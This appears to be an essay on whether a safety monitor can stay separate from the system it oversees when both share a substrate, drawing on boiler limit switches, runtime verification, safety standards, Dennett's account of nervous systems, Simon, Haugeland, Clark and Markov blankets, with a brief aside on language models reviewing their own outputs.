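# Whether a monitor can be separated from the system it oversees when both share a substrate

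## What a monitor is, and four ways it can be separate

A monitor is a part that observes a system, called the monitored system, and reports on it or intervenes in it. Boilers, aircraft, chemical plants and computer programs all have monitors. Their designers generally try to keep the monitor separate from the monitored system so that one failure does not disable both, but they often succeed only in part. The two may consist of the same tissue, run on the same processor, draw on the same power supply or even be the same program. Their shared substrate is whatever they both consist of or run on.

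An ordinary hot-water boiler shows the difficulty. Its heating controller reads the water temperature and shuts off the burner at a preset point. If the controller sticks with the burner on, the water keeps getting hotter, so the boiler also has a high-limit switch as a checker, which cuts off the fuel at a higher temperature whatever the controller is doing. Wisconsin DSPS's *High and Operating Temperature Limit Switch*, a memo from the US state's safety department, gives the usual limit as 200 °F and describes anything above 212 °F, the boiling point of water, as dangerous. Under the state's rule, each limit control must be clearly separate and have its own sensing element and operating switch. If a boiler lacks a limit control, the owner can strap one to the outside of a pipe without draining the water.

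Suppose a manufacturer now moves both jobs onto one chip, where a control program and a checking program take turns on one processor and share a power supply. In normal use the householder notices no difference, since the burner still goes off at the preset temperature and the checking program would still cut it off at 200 °F. Some real products fall between the two designs. *Best practice for high limit safety sensors*, a vendor's guide, describes heaters whose working sensor and safety sensor both plug into a single control box. A certified box probably contains two microcontrollers (small computers, each on its own chip), one for heating and one for safety.

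Once both programs run on one chip, a dip in the supply voltage can upset them together. An error in the control program can overwrite the number 200 in the checking program's memory. Local heating on the chip can push both programs off in the same direction, and such errors can be hard to detect. Hoovinalli, in *‘Mind The Gap’ Between Redundant Hardware Elements for Functional Safety*, considers two identical circuits whose outputs a third circuit compares. If a common cause makes both wrong in the same way, the comparison may show nothing amiss. These are different ways of losing separation, although in ordinary speech each would mean that the checker is no longer "separate".

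### Observing and acting

Computer scientists who study monitors define the observing half of the job precisely. In runtime verification, the checking of programs while they run, a monitor follows an execution step by step and gives a verdict based on what it has observed so far. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, allows three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the boiler, the rule might be that the water never exceeds 200 °F. A single reading of 201 makes the verdict false, but any number of good readings leaves it inconclusive, because the next one may be bad. A monitor also usually observes only part of the system. In one of Bollig's examples, an error leaves no trace in any signal the monitor receives, so even a better algorithm could not distinguish faulty runs from sound ones.

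Control means acting on a system to bring it into some state or keep it there. Many devices both monitor and control. Cassar's *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) sorts software monitors by how much they intervene. Some only flag a violation. Others change the running system after a violation, to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. Enforcement monitors sit between the system and its surroundings, where they can suppress a wrong action before it takes effect or insert a missing one. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a similar range of devices in industrial plants. Alarms alert an operator, trips (such as the boiler's high-limit switch) return the plant to a safe state once a reading has crossed a limit, and interlocks block control actions that might start a hazard.

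One reason to let a monitor act is that a report helps only if someone responds to it correctly. Where safety depends on an operator answering an alarm, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system and typically assumes that he or she will fail to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over training and alarm design may reduce this to one in a hundred. A switch that closes the fuel line itself removes the need for an operator to respond.

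A monitor can also have the opposite fault and act without reporting. Wisconsin DSPS notes that after a high-limit switch trips, the burner restarts once the water cools, unless the owner has bought a model with a manual reset. A boiler with a stuck controller could therefore rely on its high-limit switch for months without anyone knowing. With a manual reset, someone would find out, because they would have to go to the boiler and press the button.

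A monitor that must intervene promptly also needs a close connection to the system it monitors. In *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques*, Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues (2017) arrange software monitors on a spectrum from loosely to tightly connected, using the example rule that no user may make a transaction before logging in. At the loose end, the program records each event in the monitor's buffer and carries on, so the monitor may discover a forbidden transaction only after the program has moved on. At the tight end, the whole program halts at every event until the check is complete, so the monitor catches the violation immediately but the program runs more slowly. The demand for separateness seems to forbid the close connection that prompt intervention requires.

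A monitor that intervenes differs from a controller more in its purpose than in its ability to act. At ATLAS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN, the control system puts the equipment into the states needed for data-taking and also watches its parameters. A Detector Safety System can override the control system and put the equipment into a safe state. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes this safety system as a dedicated layer that works independently of routine control. Both systems observe and act. The same is true of the boiler, where the controller has a thermometer and the checker has a switch. The checker is the monitor because its task is to catch faults in the controller and the burner it drives.

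### What the two can share

A monitor and a monitored system can share a great deal or very little. From shallow to deep, the main levels are these:

- Power and casing. The two are distinct devices that use one electricity supply or sit in one box, where they meet the same heat, damp and vibration. The boiler rules that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes allow for this in the case of electronic temperature displays: the display runs off the boiler's own supply, but it must have a backup.
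- Processor and memory. Two programs run on one computer. Each can in principle write over the other's data or use up the other's time. A draft revision of part 3 of the international safety standard 61508, from the IEC (2025), has an annex on preventing such interference, which treats "spatial" and "temporal" independence under separate headings. The finished edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.
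- Program or weights. The monitor and the monitored system use the same instructions, or the same learned numbers. If the routine that converts a voltage into a temperature contains a mistake, both make it.
- Internal representations. The monitor reads quantities that the monitored system has already computed. A boiler checker of this kind would look at the controller's running estimate of the water temperature and never at the water.
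- Inputs. Both rely on the same information from outside, such as one thermometer.

Finally, a monitor can have separate inputs. Its judgments depend on them, and devices that have nothing else in common can still share an input. Some respectable designs share inputs on purpose. In the simplest pattern in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), the monitor receives the same inputs as a complex function, uses them to work out whether the function's output can be valid, and either disconnects a bad output or marks it as invalid. This design is attractive because the monitor can be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, while the complex function meets a laxer standard. The monitor catches errors that arise between input and output, but if the input is false, it will approve an output correctly calculated from it.

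Language models are one example of sharing at the deeper levels. A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and writes by repeating this step. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. When a model reviews its own answer, the monitor and the monitored system have the same weights. A monitor can also be a small classifier that reads the model's activations, in which case it depends on representations that the model produced.

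### Four senses of "separate"

A monitor can be separate in the sense that a boundary divides its parts from those of the monitored system. On the chip this boundary is easy to draw, because the program listing shows where the control program ends and the checking program begins. But it doesn't protect the checker, because the control program can still overwrite the checker's limit. With two devices, the boundary can be harder to find. Each device has its own thermometer and switch, but suppose that both switches close the same fuel valve. HSE counts every element that a safety function needs, including power supplies, as part of the safety system. By that rule the valve belongs to the checker, yet the controller uses it every day. The checker's thermometer, switch and setting are as safe as before, because the controller still can't reach them. The doubt about the boundary arises because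 the devices share an effector, the device that turns a signal into a closed pipe. Sharing a transducer, such as a thermometer, would raise the same doubt.

Isolation means that the monitored system cannot alter the monitor or switch it off. The monitor can still act on the system, since the checker must be able to stop the burner. How much of the controller's state the checker can observe is a separate property, visibility. The checker is isolated from the controller when they are in separate boxes and no wire runs from the controller to the checker. It loses that isolation if the installer adds a wire that lets the controller suspend it during maintenance.

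Failure independence means that a failure of the monitor or the system does not make a failure of the other more likely. If the boiler's controller and checker each fail to shut off the burner one time in a hundred when the water is too hot, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in ten thousand. Sakharov adds a shared cause that defeats both protections at once. If that cause has probability *c*, and the separate failures have probabilities *a* and *b* in its absence, the chance that both fail is roughly *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*. If the shared cause occurs one time in a thousand, the chance that both fail rises from one in ten thousand to about eleven in ten thousand. The shared cause accounts for about ten of those eleven, so making either device more reliable on its own hardly helps.

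Isolation does not guarantee failure independence, since two well-isolated controls may be in the same boiler room when it floods. The maintenance wire breaks isolation but barely changes the probability that a worn part or loose contact will lead to a joint breakdown, because such faults hardly ever produce the exact signal that suspends the checker. A programmer's mistake can produce that signal every time, and so can an intruder who has rewritten the control program. Engineers use the term "independence" for protection against both kinds of trouble. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), for example, calls for an analysis of both common causes and cascading failures, which spread from one part to the other. HSE likewise defines independence as the ability to act alone, without depending on other systems or common utilities or being open to their influence.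 This combined definition does little harm for a boiler with two plain switches, but on a shared chip it can hide the fact that a designer has secured isolation or failure independence and lost the other.

Evidential independence means that the monitor's evidence and standards do not come from the monitored system. Suppose a controller and its checker are in separate boxes, with separate power supplies and no maintenance wire, but the checker takes its readings from the controller's thermometer. The thermometer is strapped to a rusty patch of pipe, so it reads 150 °F when the water is at 210 °F. Wisconsin DSPS tells installers to clean the pipe and file down the high spots to prevent this problem. The controller keeps the burner on, and although the two devices are isolated, the checker finds nothing wrong because it relies on the same false reading. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous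 Systems* (2021) warns of the same weakness where a machine-learning sensor and the guard that checks it rely on a similar stream of input data.

A poor thermometer is a common cause of failure as well as bad evidence, so it damages failure independence too. A standard can go wrong even when nothing is faulty. If a checker sets its limit ten degrees above the controller's setting, and the householder turns the controller up to 205 °F, the limit moves to 215 °F while both devices work as their makers intended. Rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature guard against this by requiring the maker to build the high-limit control so that nobody can set it above the boiler's maximum temperature. Evidence can also be independent without isolation. A second thermometer, connected only to the checking program on the shared chip, gives that program its own temperature reading, but the control program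 can still overwrite the limit used to check that reading.

Designers can restore some of the separation that two safety channels lose when they share a chip. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), from the German accident insurers' research institute, sets out conditions for putting both channels on one chip, which it also calls a substrate. Each channel needs its own physical block at a minimum distance from the other, measures against disturbance through the power supply, such as a dedicated supply for each block, and self-tests with a diagnostic coverage of at least 60%. Even so, safety engineers rule out using a single chip where the risks are particularly high. Most of these measures are specific to silicon circuits and have no obvious counterpart when the shared substrate is a program, a brain or a set of learned weights. For each of these, the question is which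 of the four kinds of separation (boundary, isolation, failure independence and evidential independence) can survive the sharing, and what must be given up to keep them.

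## Dennett on where a control system ends

The parts of a brain that check other parts are made of the same kinds of cell and share the same blood supply, and no program listing shows where one part ends and another begins. In *Kinds of Minds*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996) argued that the nervous system, which controls the body, has no clean boundary with the rest of the body. He was writing about controllers rather than monitors, but his account offers a simple way to look for the edge of either, which is to find the places where information passes from one medium into another.

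### Transducers, effectors and the ship's wheel

A transducer is a device that converts information from one medium to another. A photocell turns light into an electrical signal, and a microphone does the same for sound. The two-metal spring in a thermostat turns a change of temperature into a bend, which typically sends an electrical signal to a heater. In the eye, the rods and cones turn light into nerve signals. In the ear, the eardrum first turns sound waves into vibrations, and hair cells deeper inside then turn those into nerve signals. An effector works in the other direction. It responds to a signal by making something happen in another medium, such as bending an arm, closing a pore or making a noise.

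By this standard, a computer has a clear boundary. The keyboard, mouse, microphone and camera all convert what reaches them into bits, and everything further in is bits. Dennett defines the boundary by medium rather than position, so a sensor inside the case that detects overheating is still an input device. It converts information about the computer's heat, which counts as part of its physical surroundings, into the common electronic medium.

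His main example is a ship whose steering wheel is far from its rudder. Ropes could link the two, or gears and bicycle chains, or hoses full of oil, all of which carry the helmsman's effort to the rudder. A shipbuilder could instead run a few thin wires, with a transducer at the wheel to signal how far it has turned and a motor at the rudder to supply the force. A return signal can stiffen the wheel so that the helmsman feels the pressure of the water. Early power steering in cars lacked this feedback, which was dangerous.

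Once the link carries information and almost no energy, the signal can travel equally well as electrons in a wire, light in a glass fibre or radio waves. A motor at the end of a wire needs only the right message at the right time, so any controller that sends it will do. A wheel on ropes, by contrast, has to suit the rudder in strength, gearing and stretch, so replacing the wheel may require new rigging. Delay and distortion can still cause problems, as they do in mechanical links, which is why elastic bands make worse steering cables than wire does. Dennett calls such a control system media-neutral, and gives a television's remote control and a car's electronic ignition as examples. Their makers can exchange one control system for another with no loss of function.

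### Why a nervous system is different

The earliest control systems protected bodies, and they had no centre. A plant senses a change and reacts to it in the same place, with some slow coordination through its fluids. Animals have similar chemical systems. Some molecules in the blood act directly, such as by destroying an invader, while others carry messages, such as a signal to speed up the heart. Nerves came later and added a faster medium, electrical pulses, but they had to work with the chemistry that was already there.

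The nervous system itself also relies on chemistry. At a synapse, where two nerve cells meet, a pulse in one cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and set off pulses in the other. Each synapse therefore contains a tiny effector and a tiny transducer. Other molecules, called neuromodulators, bind to matching receptors on nerve cells and change how those cells behave. Nerve cells also secrete such substances into the rest of the body. Dennett concludes that the system has transducers at almost every joint, and effectors everywhere too.

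His argument comes to this:

1. A control system comes apart cleanly from what it controls if all the important interactions between them pass through identifiable transducers and effectors.
2. Engineers can build machines in this way, and often do.
3. Nervous systems evolved on top of older chemical control systems, and they convert signals between media at almost every junction.
4. So no clean edge divides a nervous system from the rest of its body.

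For the conclusion to follow, the first line needs "only if", since there might be some other way to separate a control system cleanly. Dennett evidently intends this stronger claim. Even then, a critic can reply that transducers at every junction are still transducers, and perhaps identifiable.

The number of junctions matters to Dennett partly because junctions restrict the choice of materials. Where information enters or leaves a system, the material must suit the job. A device that detects light must contain something that responds to light, and an antibody must have the right shape to grip its target. Between those points, any material that carries the signal fast enough will work. The restriction applies only at the two ends of a ship's control system, but it applies nearly everywhere in a nervous system.

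Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mind, a belief or a pain is what it does, not what it consists of. An artificial heart is a heart because it pumps blood, and functionalists have generally expected that minds could also be made of different materials. Critics reply that the material of a mind does matter. Dennett agrees, but he thinks there are only two good reasons. The material must work fast enough, and the nervous system has a very large number of transducers and effectors. He holds that both reasons support functionalism, because both concern what a material can do. Adrenaline, for example, contains no fear and matters only because of its effects in a larger system whose other parts respond to it.

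Dennett's point about speed counts against a mind made of beer cans and string, but hardly against silicon, whose signals travel much faster than nerve pulses. His main argument against silicon is the number of junctions. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, develops Dennett's point in a way that makes speed relevant to silicon again. A chip that replaced the brain's chemistry by simulating it would have a great deal to compute, and simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a lot of computing power. Cao, also a functionalist, argues that the brain's functions themselves narrow the range of things that could perform them.

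### No inner edge, and no boss

Even if the nervous system has no clean outer edge, it might have an inner one, where its signals reach the mind. Dennett calls this idea the Myth of Double Transduction. According to the myth, the sense organs turn light and sound into nerve impulses, and some central place then turns the impulses into another medium, that of consciousness. Descartes put this place in the pineal gland and thought this medium was not physical. Few researchers now believe in a non-physical medium, but Dennett thinks many still expect a special physical one. He understands why they do, since a live eyeball cut off from the brain sees nothing, and it is natural to suppose that seeing happens further in, where somebody receives the signals.

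Dennett argues that the network itself does the work of the imagined inner spectator. He devoted *The Myth of Double Transduction* (1998) to this idea and returned to it in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), which contrasts the brain with a DVD. A DVD stores colours in a form from which a player can recreate them, but the brain never recreates them. Its circuits use the impulses as they are, and the spectator's work has to be divided into smaller jobs for many lesser agents.

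Because the second conversion is a myth, a group of nerve cells that monitors another receives nerve signals like any other group. If the conversion did happen, a monitor inside the brain could have an excellent boundary, because everything it learned would come through one converter. Without it, Dennett's method of looking for changes of medium finds a boundary at every synapse and gives no reason to choose among them. The method finds no boundary between two programs on one chip, because the checking program reads bits that the control program wrote as bits, even though the program listing shows where each one ends. It can find a boundary between two media, but it is a poor guide to a boundary within one, which is what a monitor needs when it shares its substrate with the monitored system.

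Dennett argues that the brain has no central supervisor and that the brain does not itself rule the body. He describes it as one organ among many, which came late to control and is a "somewhat fractious servant" of the body that shelters and feeds it. The philosopher Jenann Ismael has disputed his claim that there is no central supervisor. In Dennett's account, hormones and internal organs also embody a good deal of information about the world in which an animal's ancestors lived, and the brain can use this information without holding a copy. It can try out a plan and use the body's reaction as criticism to guide it.

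A critic of this kind is close to being a monitor of the brain. Its standards come largely from evolution rather than from the plan it is reacting to, which gives it some evidential independence. But it has little isolation, because the brain helps regulate the hormones and organs that do the reacting.

### Dennett's own earlier story

Dennett himself had once drawn a clean boundary between the control system and the body. In *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston so that his body can go to Tulsa and retrieve a warhead whose radiation harms only brain tissue. They cut every nerve connecting the brain to the body and bridge each cut with a pair of radio transceivers. They describe this as merely stretching the nerves and promise that no information will be lost. The body is then like a ship steered through a signal link. By 1996, Dennett was listing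 the story among the many thought experiments that encourage people to think of themselves as the owners of their bodies.

Some of the story's comic details count against a clean separation of brain and body. When the two are more than a few miles apart, the radio delay leaves the narrator almost unable to follow a moving object with his eyes. He can also drink as much as he likes without getting drunk, and when aspirin fails to relieve a sprained wrist, he has to ask Houston to put codeine in the vat. The transceivers replace the nerves but not the bloodstream, so a hormone released by the body in Tulsa would never reach the brain either. The promise that nothing would be lost therefore holds only if the blood carries nothing important between them.

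In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) work through what the vat would have to do to sustain a brain. Blood flow in the brain follows nerve activity from place to place and moment to moment, so the vat would need a pump and a circulation that responded equally finely, along with a way to replenish oxygen, glucose, salts and proteins. Much of the brain's activity starts within the brain, so no outside operator could set the supply in advance. The brain would have to help regulate the apparatus that regulated it. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that a vat capable of all this would be a substitute body, and that brain and body are inseparable in explaining consciousness.

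Their argument is strong against the idea that the vat is a mere container. It is weaker as a case against any boundary, because a substitute body is still distinct from the brain inside it. It does undermine the idea that the brain is isolated, since anything so closely involved in supplying the brain can also disable it.

The story then describes an even more complete swap. Before the mission, technicians had built a computer copy of the narrator's brain. For weeks, they fed both the same signals from the body and compared their outputs, which were identical. The narrator points out that this did not prove that the copy had the brain's functional structure. When he later flips a switch that transfers his body from one to the other, he notices nothing, even in the middle of a sentence. In *What Am I?* (2015), Ismael recalls being persuaded by the story that neither brain nor body was essential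 to being oneself.

### Many junctions or no boundary

A ship with a million signal wires between bridge and rudder would still have a bridge and a rudder. Someone could in principle locate the boundary between them by listing the wires. Cutting all the wires would be hard and reconnecting them harder, but the difficulty would come from their number. If Dennett's argument rested only on the number of junctions, the critic's reply would succeed.

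Many of Dennett's junctions are inside the nervous system, not on its edge. A synapse usually has a nerve cell on each side of the gap, so the signal changes medium twice and ends up back in the nervous system. Two chips in one computer might similarly exchange data by light, with a conversion at each end, and the computer would still have an edge. The junctions that matter here are the ones where nerve cells release substances into the rest of the body or respond to substances from it. Dennett doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, which makes the edge look more broken than his examples show.

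He has a better case where one component does two jobs. The molecule ATP carries energy within cells, and nerve cells also use it as a signal. Counting ATP as part of the control system would bring in part of the body's fuel supply, while counting it as part of the rest of the body would take away one of the control system's signals. Cao holds that evolution has bound up the brain's metabolic and information-carrying processes in this way quite generally. Listing more junctions would not settle which side such a component belongs to. The boiler's shared fuel valve raised the same doubt at a single point, but in a brain it arises at many.

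Signals that spread through tissue, such as the gas nitric oxide, are a milder problem. They act at definite places but reach those places without a dedicated connection that could be cut. So Dennett's conclusion is sound if "no clean edge" means that the boundary is disputed in many places, but it doesn't follow that there is no boundary at all. The philosophers John Haugeland and Andy Clark have offered other accounts of what makes a junction an interface.

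### The replaced nerve and the changed locks

Dennett allows that nervous systems are media-neutral up to a point. In his example, a patient has lost the auditory nerve to cancer, but the sound-sensitive parts of the ear still work. A tiny wire can replace the nerve if both ends are compatible with the healthy tissue they connect to, and "Hearing is restored," he writes. The device surgeons actually use in such cases works differently and usually provides poorer hearing.

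A patient first received this device, the auditory brainstem implant, in 1979. The review *Auditory Brainstem Implants* describes a microphone and speech processor worn outside the head, and electrodes that stimulate the cochlear nucleus, a relay station for hearing in the brainstem. The implant replaces the ear's transducers as well as the auditory nerve. Bennion, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Audiologic Outcomes with Auditory Brainstem Implantation Including Successful Open Set Speech Perception*, followed sixteen patients at one American centre. All sixteen became aware of sound, and fourteen gained at least an early understanding of speech, with or without lip-reading. Most people with these implants still communicate mainly by lip-reading, sign language or speech-recognition technology. Two of the sixteen, who had each received an implant on the second side, did far better, understanding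 57% and 92% of test sentences by sound alone.

The problems arise largely where the device meets the tissue. *Ten-year follow-up of auditory brainstem implants* (Veronese, Cambiaghi and colleagues, 2023) identifies the number of electrodes that produce any sensation of hearing as a major limit. In the patients whom Bennion and colleagues followed, an average of twelve electrodes stood in for a nerve with thousands of fibres. Two patients had persistent sensations other than sound, dizziness in one and an unpleasant feeling in the left arm in the other. The patient who reached 92% at first heard voices as squealing, and improved over six months of training. His brain had to adapt to the implant, whereas a ship's rudder motor does not have to adapt when someone replaces the wheel.

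These results are evidence against Dennett's exception but fit his general view, since even one pathway is hard to replace without loss. They provide little evidence about whether the pathway has a boundary, because surgeons know where the auditory nerve ends but have difficulty connecting something else there.

Dennett also concedes that "in principle" all the chemical locks between nerve cells could be replaced with a different set. This would not make the controller separable from the body. New locks need new keys, and many of the substances that serve as keys also work elsewhere in the body, so a thorough replacement would have to change the body along with the nervous system. The result would be a whole organism made of different materials, which a functionalist would expect to be possible, and its controller would be as entangled with its body as before. Dennett similarly thinks teleportation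 could preserve a person only by transmitting information about the whole body.

The concession does show that the entanglement is a product of history. Dennett says changing the locks is practically impossible because so much of the body already relies on them. An engineer starting with an empty circuit board doesn't have that constraint.

### Whether a clean swap is the right test

Dennett shifts between calling a control system separate and calling it interchangeable, but either can be true without the other. A steering wheel connected to a rudder by ropes is separate from the rudder, even though a new wheel may not work until someone changes the rigging. The reverse case, where a system is interchangeable but not separate, is more serious for a monitor. The maker of the shared boiler chip can replace its checking program with an improved one without making the boiler run worse, but the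 new program is no better isolated than the old one.

A monitor can be worse if it is perfectly interchangeable with the system it oversees. The computer copy in Dennett's story would be a good replacement for the brain because it responds to everything as the brain does. But if the brain misjudged something, the copy would misjudge it too, and technicians comparing the outputs would see perfect agreement. They could still discover a breakdown that affected only one of the two, such as a blocked tube in the vat, but not a mistake that the copy had inherited.

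The test also depends on how long it runs. The narrator flips his switch every few months and notices no difference, until one day a different voice takes over and explains that the two brains fell out of sync about two weeks earlier. A slight difference in their states had made them respond differently to the same input, and the gap grew. Cao makes the related point that a nerve cell's output should include the changes it makes to its own state, because those affect what it does next. A replacement cell that sends the same signals as the original today may therefore send different ones next month.

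How much the replacement has to do also matters. Cao doubts that anything very different from a brain could reproduce everything a brain does, but is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, where far fewer properties matter. This helps the case for building a monitor with a narrow job, such as keeping water below 200 °F.

### From controllers to monitors

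Dennett's search for transducers and effectors can also be applied to monitors. To find how a monitor connects to the system it oversees, one can list every place where something passes between them. As his story of the vat shows, the list should include supplies such as blood or electricity as well as signals. By his evolutionary argument, a monitor added late to a system full of local controls will probably need many connections to it, as nerves did when they were added to older chemical controls.

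Concluding "no independent monitor" from "no clean edge" requires also assuming that what crosses the edge can alter, disable or mislead the monitor. Dense two-way exchange is often an advantage for a controller. A monitor might receive readings through a thousand connections and remain isolated, as long as nothing arriving through them can change its settings or stop it. The boiler's checker lost its isolation through one maintenance wire.

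A monitor can be physically distinct from the system it oversees and still depend on it. An alarm on Dennett's ship might compare the position of the wheel with that of the rudder. It sits in its own box on the bridge, and a sailor could replace it in minutes. But it infers the rudder's position from the steering system's own sensor, which is on the motor and connected to the alarm by a single wire. If the shaft between motor and rudder breaks, the motor will keep turning as ordered, and the alarm will stay silent while the rudder hangs loose.

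A monitor also needs an effector, if only to make a report. In the last two weeks of Dennett's story, the brain that is not in control of the body receives everything the body senses and disagrees with much of what it does, but cannot move the body or speak. The only switch that could change this is strapped to the body's waist, and the other brain controls the hand that flips it.

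## Interfaces and Markov blankets as definitions of a boundary

Dennett's search for transducers and effectors finds a boundary only where information changes medium, so it cannot separate two programs on one chip. Structural and statistical definitions don't depend on the medium, so they could in principle find a boundary inside a single chip, program or brain. Structural definitions place the boundary where parts interact weakly or in an orderly way. Statistical definitions place it at a set of variables that contains all the information one side carries about the other.

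### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the structural approach its classic form. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is an insulated building that thick inner walls divide into rooms and thin partitions divide further into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a guide to the essay, explains that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

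Simon expected evolution to favour systems built from stable units. In his parable, telephone calls keep interrupting two watchmakers, who each build watches of a thousand parts. One loses all his work on a watch whenever he puts it down unfinished. The other builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses very little work when interrupted. Dennett's account of evolution suggests less separation, because nerves developed on top of chemical controls that were already present throughout the body. Simon's account may explain why a body has organs at all, while Dennett's may explain why a system that reaches into every organ lacks a clear boundary.

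By Simon's standard, the boiler's two programs are nearly decomposable even when they share a chip. Each step of the control program depends heavily on other steps of the same program and hardly at all on the checking program. But the links that endanger the checker are among the weakest in the system. The maintenance wire might carry a signal only once in ten years, but one signal is enough to suspend the checker. According to the introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, Simon hoped that the connections that cut across a system's hierarchy would matter less than the rest. That hope is reasonable for predicting how a system usually behaves, but it is a poor basis for designing a monitor, which exists for the rare occasions when something goes wrong.

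### Haugeland's interfaces and Clark's reply

The philosopher John Haugeland used an account of what kind of link separates two parts to argue that the mind has no boundary with the body or the world. *Mind embodied and embedded* describes the three as mixed together so much that it undermines the distinction between them. *Haugeland on Systems*, by Ken Aizawa, quotes the definitions behind this argument. An interface is a point of contact between components where the relevant interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple". A component is a fairly self-contained part that interacts with other components only through interfaces and has no interfaces inside it at the same level. A system is a fairly self-contained whole made up of such components.

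In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher use a university to explain Haugeland's distinction between high-bandwidth interaction, which occurs within a component, and low-bandwidth interaction, which occurs between components. A philosophy department may have offices all over the campus, so location is a poor guide to what belongs to it. Its members argue at length about whom to hire and then send the dean a short report, so the boundary between the department and the dean's office lies at the report.

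Haugeland then considered how he drives from Berkeley to San Jose. He picks the right road, stays on it and gets off at the end. He needs no stored map because he responds to the road continuously and in great detail. If he had used a memorized map, everyone would count it as part of his ability to find the way. The road does the same job through the same kind of rich interaction, so he counts it as part of that ability too. He thought human perception and action generally worked like this, with no simple point of contact that could serve as an interface.

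In *Re-Inventing Ourselves* (2007), the British philosopher Andy Clark agreed that the nature of the interaction determines where an interface is, but saw no reason why the interaction had to be simple. His counterexample is a network of computers with extremely fast connections. The network can work as a single resource, and a great deal of information flows between the machines. They are still clearly distinct, because someone can unplug one at a well-defined point and plug in another, and the first can then join another network or work alone. An interface can therefore carry a lot of information, as long as one can replace or adjust the parts on either side independently.

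Clark's other examples suggest that replaceability is a matter of degree. Blind people learned to detect objects using a head-mounted camera connected to a pad that pressed patterns onto their backs, and they could later switch to a hand-held camera without any loss. In another experiment, a monkey had learned to move a cursor using electrodes in its brain. When researchers added a robot arm to the loop, the monkey's performance fell sharply and took two days of practice to recover. By Clark's standard, the camera has a clear interface with its user, and the robot arm has a less clear one.

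Even without Clark's reply, rich interaction would not make one thing part of another. Adams and Maher give the example of the governor on Watt's steam engine, in which spinning weights control a throttle valve. The weights and the valve constantly respond to each other, but the weights are not part of the valve. Adams and Maher defend Haugeland by pointing out that he claimed the driver and the road together form a larger system for finding the way, not that one is part of the other. A monitor that exchanges information with the monitored system at every step may likewise form a larger system with it, and a designer can still ask which part of that system does the monitoring.

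Aizawa raises a different problem for Haugeland. Anatomy textbooks describe a muscular system, although most muscles have no contact with one another, and the muscles that turn the eye do not interact in any natural way with those of the calf. A common function and mechanism seem to unite them. Critics replied that two mobile phones also share a function and a mechanism without forming a system, and that the muscles, bones and tendons of one arm are a better example of a system than all the muscles of the body. The objection is therefore stronger against Haugeland's account of the word "system" than against his account of an interface.

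One critic recommended the philosopher Carl Craver's intervention-based account, in which, roughly, a part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. The shared power supply is a component of both the boiler's controller and its checker by this test, which is consistent with HSE's rule that a safety system includes its power supply.

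Clark's definition suits monitors better than Haugeland's. A monitor that halts the program at every event might count as being in high-bandwidth interaction with it, in which case Haugeland's definition would place no boundary between them. Clark's still would, because an engineer can remove the monitor and install another. But both philosophers look for points of contact where the interaction is reliable and well-defined, and a dip in the supply voltage reaches both of the boiler's programs without passing through any such point.

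### Markov blankets

A statistical definition of a boundary can account for links that nobody designed, because it counts any dependence between two things, whatever path produces it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for a set of variables that separates one part of a model from the rest. Someone who knows the values of those variables can learn nothing more about that part from the rest of the model.

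Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain Markov blankets with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house. Movement can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours may telephone the owner if they hear it. The blanket around "movement" consists of its direct causes (burglar and cat), its direct effect (the alarm) and the other direct cause of that effect (the surge). An owner who knows the state of all four learns nothing more about movement from the neighbours' calls. The surge belongs in the blanket because it is another possible cause of the alarm. If the alarm went off without a surge, movement is the likely explanation.

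The general condition is

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much someone who already knows the state of the blanket would still learn about the inside by examining the outside. It is zero exactly when the inside and the outside are independent given every possible state of the blanket.

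Suppose the boiler's controller S and its checker M both copy one sensor, B, which reads 1 when the water is too hot and 0 otherwise, with equal probability. In the first design, S and M have separate power supplies, and each copy independently resets to 0 with probability 0.1. If B is 0, both copies are 0. If B is 1, each copy is 1 with probability 0.9, and whether the controller's copy has reset gives no information about the checker's. So I(S; M | B) = 0. For someone who does not know B, either copy gives about 0.56 bits of information about the other, all of it due to the shared sensor.

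In the second design, S and M share one supply, and a single fault with probability 0.1 resets both. If B is 0, there is again nothing to learn. If B is 1, both copies are 1 with probability 0.9 and both are 0 with probability 0.1, so either copy completely reveals the other. The uncertainty it removes is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

B equals 1 half the time, so the average is I(S; M | B) ≈ 0.23 bits. This is above zero because the shared supply connects the system to the monitor without going through the sensor.

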